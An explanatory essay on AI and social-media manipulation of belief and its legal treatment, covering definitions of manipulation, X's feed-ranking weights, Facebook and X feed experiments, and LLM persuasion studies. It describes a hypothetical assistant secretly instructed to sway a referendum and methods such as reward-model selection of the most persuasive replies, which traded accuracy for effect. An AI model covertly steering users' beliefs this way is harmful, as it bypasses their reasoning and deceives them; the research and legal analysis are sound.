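# Manipulation of Belief by AI Systems and Social Media, and Whether the Law Can Treat It as a Separate Harm

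## Persuasion, manipulation and the parts of a legal wrong

To manipulate belief is to influence what people think by bypassing or weakening their ability to weigh reasons, often without their noticing. Advertisers, politicians and family members have always done it. Automated feeds, which choose what each user of a social network sees, have widened its reach, and so have chat assistants built on large language models, AI systems that learn to write by training on very large amounts of text. A company that runs such an assistant can talk privately with millions of people at once, and can change what all of them hear with one instruction that no user sees.

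The law often provides a remedy when influence of this kind costs people money or injures them. Much of the applicable law is damage-based, meaning that a claimant must show a recognised loss such as injury, lost property or lost money. If the influence changes only a belief or a vote, there may be no such loss. Whether the law could treat the influence itself as a wrong depends on how clearly manipulation can be distinguished from other ways of changing a mind, and on what elements a legal wrong must have.

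### Five ways to change a mind

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, explain most of the differences with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She might point out that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so a late shift would bring more commissions. This is rational persuasion, because she gives her reasons openly and the staff can weigh them and say no. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she coerces them by leaving only one acceptable option, though they still understand what is happening. If she makes the same threat without the authority to fire anyone, she deceives them by making them believe something false.

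Nudging, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means arranging a choice so that people tend to pick one thing, without removing any option or changing its price much. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging. It would be manipulation if, during a couple's disagreement, one partner knew that the other still felt guilty about something unrelated from the week before and mentioned it to wear them down. This involves no lie or threat, and every option stays open.

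The categories overlap. Most writers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, and some nudges are manipulative too. Susser and colleagues count a nudge as manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness in how people make decisions. By that test, nutrition labels are not manipulative, but a message from the state of Minnesota telling residents that 90% of them pay their taxes might be, because its purpose may have been hidden even though the figure was true. Defenders of nudging reply that some food has to go at eye level, so putting fruit there on purpose cannot be manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers this well by pointing out that passengers on a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not permit anyone to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The same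 objection and reply apply to chat assistants, which cannot answer a question without including some facts and leaving out others.

Susser and colleagues reserve the word "persuasion" for the rational kind, while *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation. The broad sense, which covers any attempt to change someone's belief or behaviour by communication, suits the evidence better, because experiments with AI systems can usually show that people changed their minds but much less often whether rational persuasion or manipulation changed them.

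### The definitions and a frightening advertisement

Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, including whether an advertisement that is true but plays on fear counts. Suppose a burglar alarm company broadcasts a film of a child lying awake while footsteps cross the floor below. A caption correctly gives the number of burglaries in the city last year, but the city is large and the risk to any one household is small.

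For Susser and colleagues, the alarm film is probably not manipulation. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of, and the film's viewers know that they are watching an advertisement meant to scare them. Sunstein had objected that "hidden" is too hard to define, asking whether a government that puts gruesome pictures on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people manage with reliable assumptions, and that smokers can guess why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. The pictures would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to put them there to turn smokers into drinkers. By the same reasoning, the film would be manipulative if the company disguised it as a police notice.

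Secret targeting might have the same effect. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt insecure; Facebook called the report misleading. A film sent only to people whose online behaviour suggests they are anxious this week looks the same as one sent to everyone, but its viewers cannot easily learn why they received it.

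This definition excludes nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure because people notice them, although most people would call them manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept this exclusion. In their view, someone who cannot resist open pressure has been coerced, and someone who could resist but gives in has merely acted on bad reasons. That is a strained reading of a guilt trip, but the problem matters less when the complaint about a system is that it worked in secret.

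Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, instead defines manipulation by the state of mind the influencer is trying to produce. It is "the attempt to get someone to adopt any faulty mental state", such as a false belief or a fear out of proportion to the danger. He does not object to fear as such, and sees nothing manipulative in campaigns that warn of the dangers of smoking or texting while driving, or in Churchill's wartime speeches. By his definition, the alarm film is manipulative if it makes a small risk feel imminent, even though its caption is accurate. He also sees a strong case that the "Daisy" advertisement of the 1964 American presidential campaign, in which a small child counts petals just before a nuclear explosion, was manipulative, although its purpose of turning voters against Barry Goldwater was plain to everyone.

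The account must specify whose standard of proportion applies. If the owner of the alarm company sincerely believes that burglars are everywhere, he is manipulating people when judged by the facts, but not when judged by his own beliefs. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on a single campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose beliefs would count. When a machine writes the text, there may be nobody who held any view about it. The account also has trouble with open pressure such as emotional blackmail, which need not produce a faulty belief or emotion. Noggle tries to repair this in his 2025 "Mistake Account" by adding a second kind of mistake, acting against one's own better judgement. Whether pressure works that way is still disputed.

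Sunstein (2025), *Defining Manipulation*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject, defines manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016) had described a manipulative act as one that does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. Sunstein's test gives a mixed result for the alarm film. The caption gives viewers something to think about, but the footsteps make thinking harder, and how far the caption makes up for the footsteps is a matter of judgement.

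Susser and colleagues make this point against the 2016 version. "Sufficiently" is a value judgement, and it leads to an odd result. If a hidden trick to free a kidnap victim is justified, then it engaged the kidnapper's reason as much as it ought to have, so it was not manipulation, although Sunstein himself calls it that. Replacing "sufficiently engage" with "respect" leaves the value judgement in place. Sunstein acknowledges in the preface to *Manipulation* that no definition captures all of manipulation, and for legal purposes he wants only an approximate one that picks out the worst cases.

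All three accounts concern human manipulators. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask how a machine might manipulate people when its designers never meant it to. They identify four axes on which definitions of manipulation vary, but don't propose their own definition.

- Incentives concern whether the influencer gains by changing people. A trained system has such an incentive when one way for it to raise its reward runs through a change in the user, for instance when a video service earns more from users whose tastes have narrowed. The alarm company plainly has one, since frightened people buy alarms.
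- Intent, as Carroll and colleagues use the word, requires no inner life. A system has it if one can understand the system as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective, as opposed to hitting on the behaviour by chance. The company planned its film.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the influencer is trying to change them. For the film it is low.
- Harm, on one proposal that they review, means that the person would have been better off without the influence. That depends on the buyer's street and on the price of the alarm.

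Each axis is hard to measure. Examining only the training objective can miss an incentive, because a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the human text it learns from. An incentive is also not necessary for manipulation, nor is it sufficient, since a system may never act on it. Intent may lie in internal workings that nobody can yet read reliably. Covertness is hard to test because asking people whether they noticed an influence tends to make them answer yes. Measuring harm requires a baseline, because people also change without being manipulated. A good news service, for example, changes its readers' beliefs every day.

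Some philosophers would give up the search for a single test. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that manipulation is a cluster of features with no sharp boundary. Michael Klenk treats it as a kind of negligence, in which the manipulator uses whatever method works and disregards whether it shows people any reason to think or act as he wishes. Klenk's account fits better than the hidden-influence account when a feed is tuned only to hold attention and no one is trying to shape what users believe.

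Most of these accounts concern what people choose or do. Epistemic manipulation targets what a person believes, or how they come to believe it, whether or not they act on it. The philosopher Christian Tarsney draws the line differently in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. He calls an AI's statement deceptive if it leads people away from beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from choices they would endorse under those conditions. By this definition, a true statement can be deceptive, because a one-sided selection of facts may produce a belief that a better-informed reader would reject. Epistemic disempowerment is the loss of a person's or a public's ability to form accurate beliefs and judgements of their own. Manipulation can cause it, but so can an innocent habit of relying on an assistant for every answer.

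### Process harm and outcome harm

If an AI system gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and the person goes on to develop an eating disorder, El-Sayed and colleagues call this an outcome harm, a bad result that follows from influence. Process harm is the wrong of subverting someone's reasoning, whatever the result. A surgeon who tricks a patient into an operation that saves her life does process harm but no outcome harm. In this scheme, rational persuasion never does process harm and manipulation always does, but either can lead to outcome harm.

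In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) count the manipulative cues in a model's messages as a proxy for process harm and use changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. They contrast their approach with the European Union's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only when these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They add that a small harm to each individual may amount to a large one for a society.

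Whether process harm is a harm at all is disputed. Hardly any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it leaves its target worse off, because people also object to being manipulated for their own good. The usual view is that manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act, though something weightier may justify the act, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats the damage to people's autonomy as deeper than any damage to their finances. Cohen, however, holds that manipulation is not even typically bad, since people use mild forms of it all the time to put each other at ease. Autonomy may not explain the wrong in every case either, since a friend who manipulates a woman into sticking to her own decision to leave an abusive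 partner seems to support her autonomy.

Another problem with measuring process harm by counting cues is that the count includes tricks that readers see through, even though these leave their reasoning intact. The count measures what a system attempted, so showing that it injured someone requires a separate argument.

### Manufactured consent

If enough people reach the same view through manipulation, the result can look like democratic agreement. The American journalist Walter Lippmann wrote of the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that citizens act on pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, so whoever supplies the pictures can shape what they agree to. He thought modern psychology and mass communication had greatly improved the technique. He wanted independent experts to supply officials with reliable information, rather than leaving the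 public to sort things out for itself.

In *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), the economist Edward Herman and the linguist Noam Chomsky used Lippmann's phrase to criticise American news media. They argued that the media built support for the aims of government and big business without any central censor. They attributed this to five "filters": concentrated ownership, dependence on advertisers, reliance on official sources, organised complaints against unwelcome coverage, and anticommunism. Editors could believe every story they printed, because the bias lay in the selection. The book examines what the media published but does not measure how far readers came to believe it, and this gap between exposure and effect recurs throughout the subject.

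"Manufactured consent" now has two meanings. The first is agreement that someone obtains from individuals by manipulating them. They really do agree, but for reasons they might reject if they knew how they came to hold them. The second is a false appearance of public agreement, as when one firm runs thousands of invented accounts that all praise the same policy, even if nobody has changed their mind. The second can lead to the first, because people tend to follow what they think is the majority. Noggle would have much the same concern about both, because democratic governments draw their legitimacy from the consent of the governed, and manipulation appears to undermine it. Medical ethics has long applied a similar rule to individual patients, whose agreement to treatment is usually thought invalid if a doctor manipulated them into it.

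### What makes up a legal wrong

Suppose a driver carelessly runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. The cyclist's claim has five parts. The first is a protected interest, meaning something the law guards, which here is the safety of her body. The second is conduct the law forbids, which is driving through the red light. The third is damage, which is the broken leg. The fourth is causation, because her leg would not have been broken if the driver had stopped. The fifth is fault, because the driver was careless. Depending on the wrong, fault can mean intention, recklessness (knowingly running a risk) or negligence (failing to take reasonable care).

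Not every legal wrong requires all five parts. In English and American law, someone who walks across a neighbour's field without permission commits a trespass even if they do no damage. Criminal law punishes failed attempts. The maker of a defective product may have to pay even if it took all possible care. A legislature can therefore define a new wrong without damage or fault, but it then has to decide what to require instead.

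The definitions of manipulation bear on different parts of a legal wrong. Hidden influence is a kind of conduct. A faulty mental state is closer to a kind of damage, which a court would find hard to observe. Carroll and colleagues' intent axis concerns fault, and their harm axis, like causation, raises the question of what would have happened otherwise.

Who may bring a case, and how much they must prove, depends on the branch of law.

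| | Civil law | Regulatory law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The person wronged, alone or with others | A public authority, such as a consumer protection agency | The state, through a prosecutor |
| Usual standard of proof | More likely than not | Often the civil standard | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| Usual result | Compensation, or an order to stop | Fines, or an order to change a practice | Fines or imprisonment |

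"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. Many American courts, however, require "clear and convincing" evidence of fraud, and German civil courts ask whether the judge is convinced, which is a stricter test. Judges generally decline to put a number on reasonable doubt.

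Besides the burden of proof, the choice of branch affects what must be proved and how clearly the law must be drafted. A person who sues for compensation normally has to show that the conduct affected her in particular, while a regulator can often act against a practice because of its likely effect on people in general. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, and clear drafting matters most there because people should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison. A law is vague if it does not make clear what it forbids, and overbroad if it also catches harmless or protected conduct. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, Sunstein (2025) sees a serious risk of both problems in a general legal right against manipulation.

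### The referendum case

In a hypothetical case, a company runs a free chat assistant, and 1,000,000 of its users are voters in a city about to vote on a housing proposal. The company secretly instructs the assistant to favour "yes". Everything the assistant tells its users is true. As a result of the instruction, 45% of these voters support the proposal instead of 40%, a net gain of 50,000 supporters. Nobody loses any money. Later sections test each part of a legal wrong on these facts.

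## How social media feeds shape what people see and believe

In the referendum case, someone at the company picked a side and told the assistant to favour it. A social media feed can favour one side without anyone choosing it, because the software orders posts by how each user is likely to react. Since 2012, experiments on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) have measured how much this ordering changes what people feel and think. The effects are mostly small and depend on which part of the feed the researchers changed.

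### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is a recommender system, software that selects a few items for each user from far more than anyone could look through. X's feed is the easiest to follow step by step because X is the only major network that has published parts of its ranking code.

1. The platform records signals about each user, such as the posts they liked, answered or watched. In the version that X published in January 2026, the part of the system that finds posts by strangers worked from the last 128 posts a user had engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.
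2. The software gathers candidate posts. X takes some from accounts that the user follows and others from a worldwide pool.
3. For each candidate, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on.
4. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has set, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top of the screen.
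5. Whatever the user does next becomes a signal for the next round of predictions.

A score that counted only three reactions would look like this:

score = 0.5 × P(like) + 13.5 × P(reply) − 369 × P(report)

These are three of the weights that Twitter released in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described the release as the first such formula from a major platform. Suppose the software has to rank two posts for a user named Ana, using these invented probabilities.

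| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 |
| A stranger's angry post about the mayor | 4% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02 + 0.675 − 0.185 = 0.51 |

The angry post comes first, although Ana is less likely to like it than the photo. If Twitter had given a reply the same weight as a like, the photo would have ranked first. Reports lower a post's score sharply. If the model had put the chance of a report at 0.2%, the angry post would have scored below zero. The order matters because the average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today, so a post in fiftieth place will probably go unseen.

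Suppose Ana replies to a stranger's post attacking the mayor to tell him he is wrong. The feed counts her reply like any other, so similar posts score higher for her, and after a few months she may see an attack on the mayor every day. She could reasonably conclude that the whole city is furious with him. Real people wrote all of those posts, and the software that selected them has no opinion of the mayor. Herman and Chomsky described newspapers that misled by selection, but there editors chose what to print. A law that required intent would be hard to apply to the feed, because the engineer who set the weight for replies only wanted replies.

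A company could also deliberately set the weights to favor certain posts, and outsiders would struggle to notice. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called X's January release of its code a "redacted" version that nobody could use for an audit. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X released 10 to 15 times as much code later in the year, including the parameters that weigh the signals, but held back the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules. Even complete code would not show how the feed affects users, because a post's reach depends on how people respond to it, so measuring the effect takes an experiment.

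### Facebook's experiments

Facebook ran an early experiment on its news feed in January 2012, on 689,003 people. For a week it withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some posts containing negative words from another, and told neither group. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that users who saw fewer positive posts went on to write about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative ones. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The researchers concluded that emotions spread through feeds, but word counts are a rough guide to feelings, since someone whose friends all seem gloomy may keep good news to herself out of tact.

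The experiment caused an outcry because users had consented only to Facebook's general terms. The journal that published the study added a formal expression of concern. No regulator fined Facebook for the experiment.

Facebook's parent company, now Meta, later worked with outside academics on three experiments that ran for three months around the 2020 American presidential election. This time the participants consented, and the company had no power to block publication. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced the posts that users saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Among 23,377 participants, such posts made up about 54% of the feed in the comparison group and 36% in the treated group. Treated users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change detectably on any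 of eight measures, including belief in false claims and affective polarisation (the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one).

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues moved people on Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change. Another experiment removed reshared posts. According to a *Science* summary relayed in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*, people then saw far less political news and less from untrustworthy sources, but more uncivil content. Their opinions did not measurably change either.

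These results do not rule out small effects. Nyhan and colleagues could exclude effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the exact middle of the range to about the 55th percentile. The chronological-feed experiment was more sensitive, and could have detected a change in affective polarisation of about 0.03 standard deviations.

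The default feed used for comparison was also unusual. Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, and Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that these had left the feed with less misinformation than normal. Because each experiment changed a person's feed but not their friends' feeds, it could not measure effects that spread through conversation.

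Even if these experiments missed some effects, there is reason to doubt that feeds are the main cause of American polarisation. In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization among US demographic groups*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) found that polarisation grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the people least likely to be online.

### Recent experiments on X

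The newer experiments did not need the platform to cooperate. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025 under a new title, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds during the 2024 election campaign. A language model scored each political post on eight kinds of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that showed at least four. For a week, the extension moved flagged posts lower in one group's feeds and added about eleven a day to another's. Each group had its own comparison group with unchanged feeds.

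People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the long-term American trend in feelings toward the other party. The estimates are very uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People who saw more hostile posts also felt more anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw fewer felt less, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

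About 74% of participants noticed no change to their experience on X. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news service that the team had removed nothing from anyone's feed, so users could still see every post if they scrolled far enough. The feed therefore changed how people felt about their opponents by a method they had agreed to in general but mostly did not notice, which is close to what Susser and colleagues mean by hidden influence. Jeffrey Hancock, who worked on the 2012 Facebook study, was also on this team.

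In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend seven weeks on either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The algorithmic feed contained more conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts by political activists and less than half as many from news organisations.

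Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, co-author Philine Widmer acknowledged that the effects, at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, are small by convention, but said they appeared in only seven weeks.

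Switching the algorithm off did not measurably change users' views. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users who had switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists, so their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts. This may explain why Facebook's chronological feed experiment found no effect, since it too tested only switching an algorithm off, after the algorithm had had years to shape whom people followed. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, because users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample to correct for this left the results intact, but the two groups may have differed in ways that surveys did not record.

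In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the largest of the new experiments, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, including one that added posts from 95 credible news outlets and one that raised constructive posts and lowered toxic ones. Taken together, these reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations, the smallest effect in the new experiments and probably too small for even the 2020 experiments to detect. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Seven of the ten preregistered outcomes did not change, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news. The browser extension used in the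 experiment worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feed on their phones.

These findings can be reconciled. Feelings about the parties are hard to change, and they moved only when researchers selected posts by tone or source. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, whereas turning on X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts by a few percentage points. That was enough to shift opinions on current news, which are less settled than party loyalty, but mostly among Republicans and independents. The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources mainly replaced friendly posts with neutral ones, so it may not have changed exposure to the posts that affect feelings about the parties.

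The five-point gain in the referendum case is therefore within the range that a feed has produced on single questions. A chat assistant might not produce the same gain, because it writes its own arguments, while a feed can only choose among posts other people wrote.

### Cambridge Analytica and its penalties

The Cambridge Analytica scandal, the best-known scandal about political manipulation through social media, led to billions of dollars in penalties, but none were for manipulating voters. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect data about users' friends, so the app may have gathered information on as many as 87 million people. Kogan's company passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that hoped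 to predict voters' personalities from the pages they had liked and match advertisements to them. The consultancy worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's. It closed within two months of newspapers exposing the scheme in March 2018.

There is little evidence that Cambridge Analytica's work changed votes. Its executives conceded in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in the Trump campaign. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, reported in 2020 that the company had mostly used widely available techniques and that some of its staff doubted the accuracy of its models.

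The best evidence that psychological targeting works comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which found up to 50% more purchases when advertisements matched people's personalities. The advertisements were commercial, and critics objected that the groups were not truly comparable because Facebook's delivery system had influenced who saw which version. In politics, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that the average persuasive effect of campaign contact and advertising was zero.

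Regulators did not have to settle any of this to act against the companies. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their personal data, in breach of an earlier order. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, obtained another $100 million because Facebook had misled investors about the risk that others would misuse its data. Britain's Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, then the legal maximum, for failing to protect users' information. The Federal Trade Commission also found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people, because the app had promised not to collect their names or other identifying details.

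All of these cases would have stood even if the advertisements had not changed a single voter's mind. If the firm had obtained the same data honestly, the regulators would have had little to penalise, even if its advertisements had swung an election. The American jury that found against social media companies in March 2026 was also concerned with injury to a user's health, not with her opinions. In the referendum case, the company could keep every promise it had made about personal data and still win its 50,000 supporters.

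## How far conversational AI changes opinions and actions

A chat assistant can fit its arguments to what its user has just typed. In recent experiments, about ten minutes of conversation with a chatbot that argued for one side moved people's political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations led people to sign petitions and give money to charity. Most of the change in opinion faded within months, and researchers had paid nearly all the participants to chat.

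### How to make a chatbot persuasive

The simplest way to make a language model persuasive is to write a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user normally does not see. One line, such as "Be as persuasive as you can", makes a general-purpose assistant argue for a position. Commercial models rarely refuse. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had leading models argue against people's views on immigration and the minimum wage, and reported a single refusal in thousands of conversations.

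Developers can also train a model further after it has learned to write, a step called post-training. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tried two methods. The first trained the model to imitate about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. The second trained a separate "reward model" on some 56,000 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Social media feeds rank posts in much the same way, but by predicted likes and replies.

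A user's own messages also help the assistant persuade them. If a woman says she would support new housing but worries about parking, the assistant can give her reassuring facts about parking and never mention that the local school is full.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Suppose 2,000 people rate their agreement with the statement "The city should allow taller buildings" on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer randomly assigns half of them to a chatbot that argues for taller buildings and the other half to a chatbot that talks about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. If the first group averages 52 and the second 43, the persuasive effect is 9 points. The second group is necessary because people's answers change between questionnaires even when no one tries to persuade them. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in everything except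 the conversation, so researchers can attribute the gap to the conversation.

An effect of 9 points is an average shift on a 100-point scale, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. Everyone may have moved slightly, or a few people a long way, and many may have stayed on the same side of 50. For a vote, the change in the share of people who support the proposal is more useful, and Chen and colleagues measured it. Neither figure shows which individuals the chatbot persuaded, which is a problem for anyone who wants to sue.

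### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The *Levers* experiments are the largest so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They had to exchange only two rounds of messages to be paid, but on average they exchanged seven, over nine minutes. The average conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's side, and those who initially disagreed moved 15.2 points. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model on the same issue.

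The size of the model mattered less than its later training. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for the original training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, but with different post-training by OpenAI, scored 8.6 and 11.8 points. Training models to imitate successful conversations brought no clear gain, but the reward model added 2.3 points to freely available models. It raised one small model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older and far larger GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without help from a leading company. The reward model added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference.

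Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight prompts. The most effective, which told the model to supply facts and evidence, moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Two techniques from political campaigning did worse than that simple instruction. These were moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws people out through sympathetic conversation. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

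The researchers then used software to check the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims, after confirming that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but the most persuasive set-ups produced less accurate claims. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

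Despite these figures, the evidence suggests that lying does not make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Falsehoods seem to be a by-product of packing so many claims into a conversation. In the referendum case, then, the company probably loses little persuasive power by limiting its assistant to true statements.

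### Does it help to know the user?

For almost no cost, a language model can do the kind of targeting that Cambridge Analytica attempted, by writing a different message for each reader. The *Levers* experiments found little benefit from this. The researchers gave models people's initial opinions and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, gender and politics. They tried putting these data in the prompt, the training examples and the reward model. Together the three methods added 0.43 points, and no single test found a gain of more than 1 point.

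The psychologist Sandra Matz, who led the 2017 study of personality-matched advertisements, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), she and her colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals to suit different personalities, political leanings and moral outlooks. Across four studies with 1,788 people, the personalised messages were more persuasive than the non-personalised ones.

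Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Matz and colleagues used short, one-way messages, tailored to readers only through their profiles. A chatbot can respond to a user's objections even if it knows nothing about her in advance, so a profile has less to add. The measures also differed. Matz and colleagues relied largely on readers' own judgements of the messages, which do not always match what people go on to think or do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on how much they gave to charity.

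Tailoring a message to the wrong profile can also make it less persuasive than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared charity appeals written for the reader, for somebody else and for nobody in particular. Appeals written for somebody else raised the least money in both studies, while those written for the reader beat the general appeal in only one. An experiment that compares matching messages with mismatched ones, rather than with general ones, can therefore exaggerate the benefit of personalisation.

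Writers also often cite *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive. In that study, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which calls personalisation "a decisive factor", reports that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher with GPT-4 when it had information about its opponent than with a human who had none. That comparison changes both the debater and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

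Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, put the gain in persuasion from personalisation at about 3 percentage points in some studies and little or nothing in others. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because researchers use "personalisation" to mean tailoring to different things, such as a person's starting opinion or her age and income. Even the higher figure is well below the effect of the conversation itself, so a company could get most of the persuasive effect without holding any personal data except what users type.

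### From opinions to actions

It is easier to change people's answers to a questionnaire than to get them to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. The conversations lasted seven minutes on average. People who had talked to the chatbot about the petition were more likely to sign than people who had chatted about a neutral topic, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment they also gave about 8p more from a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition.

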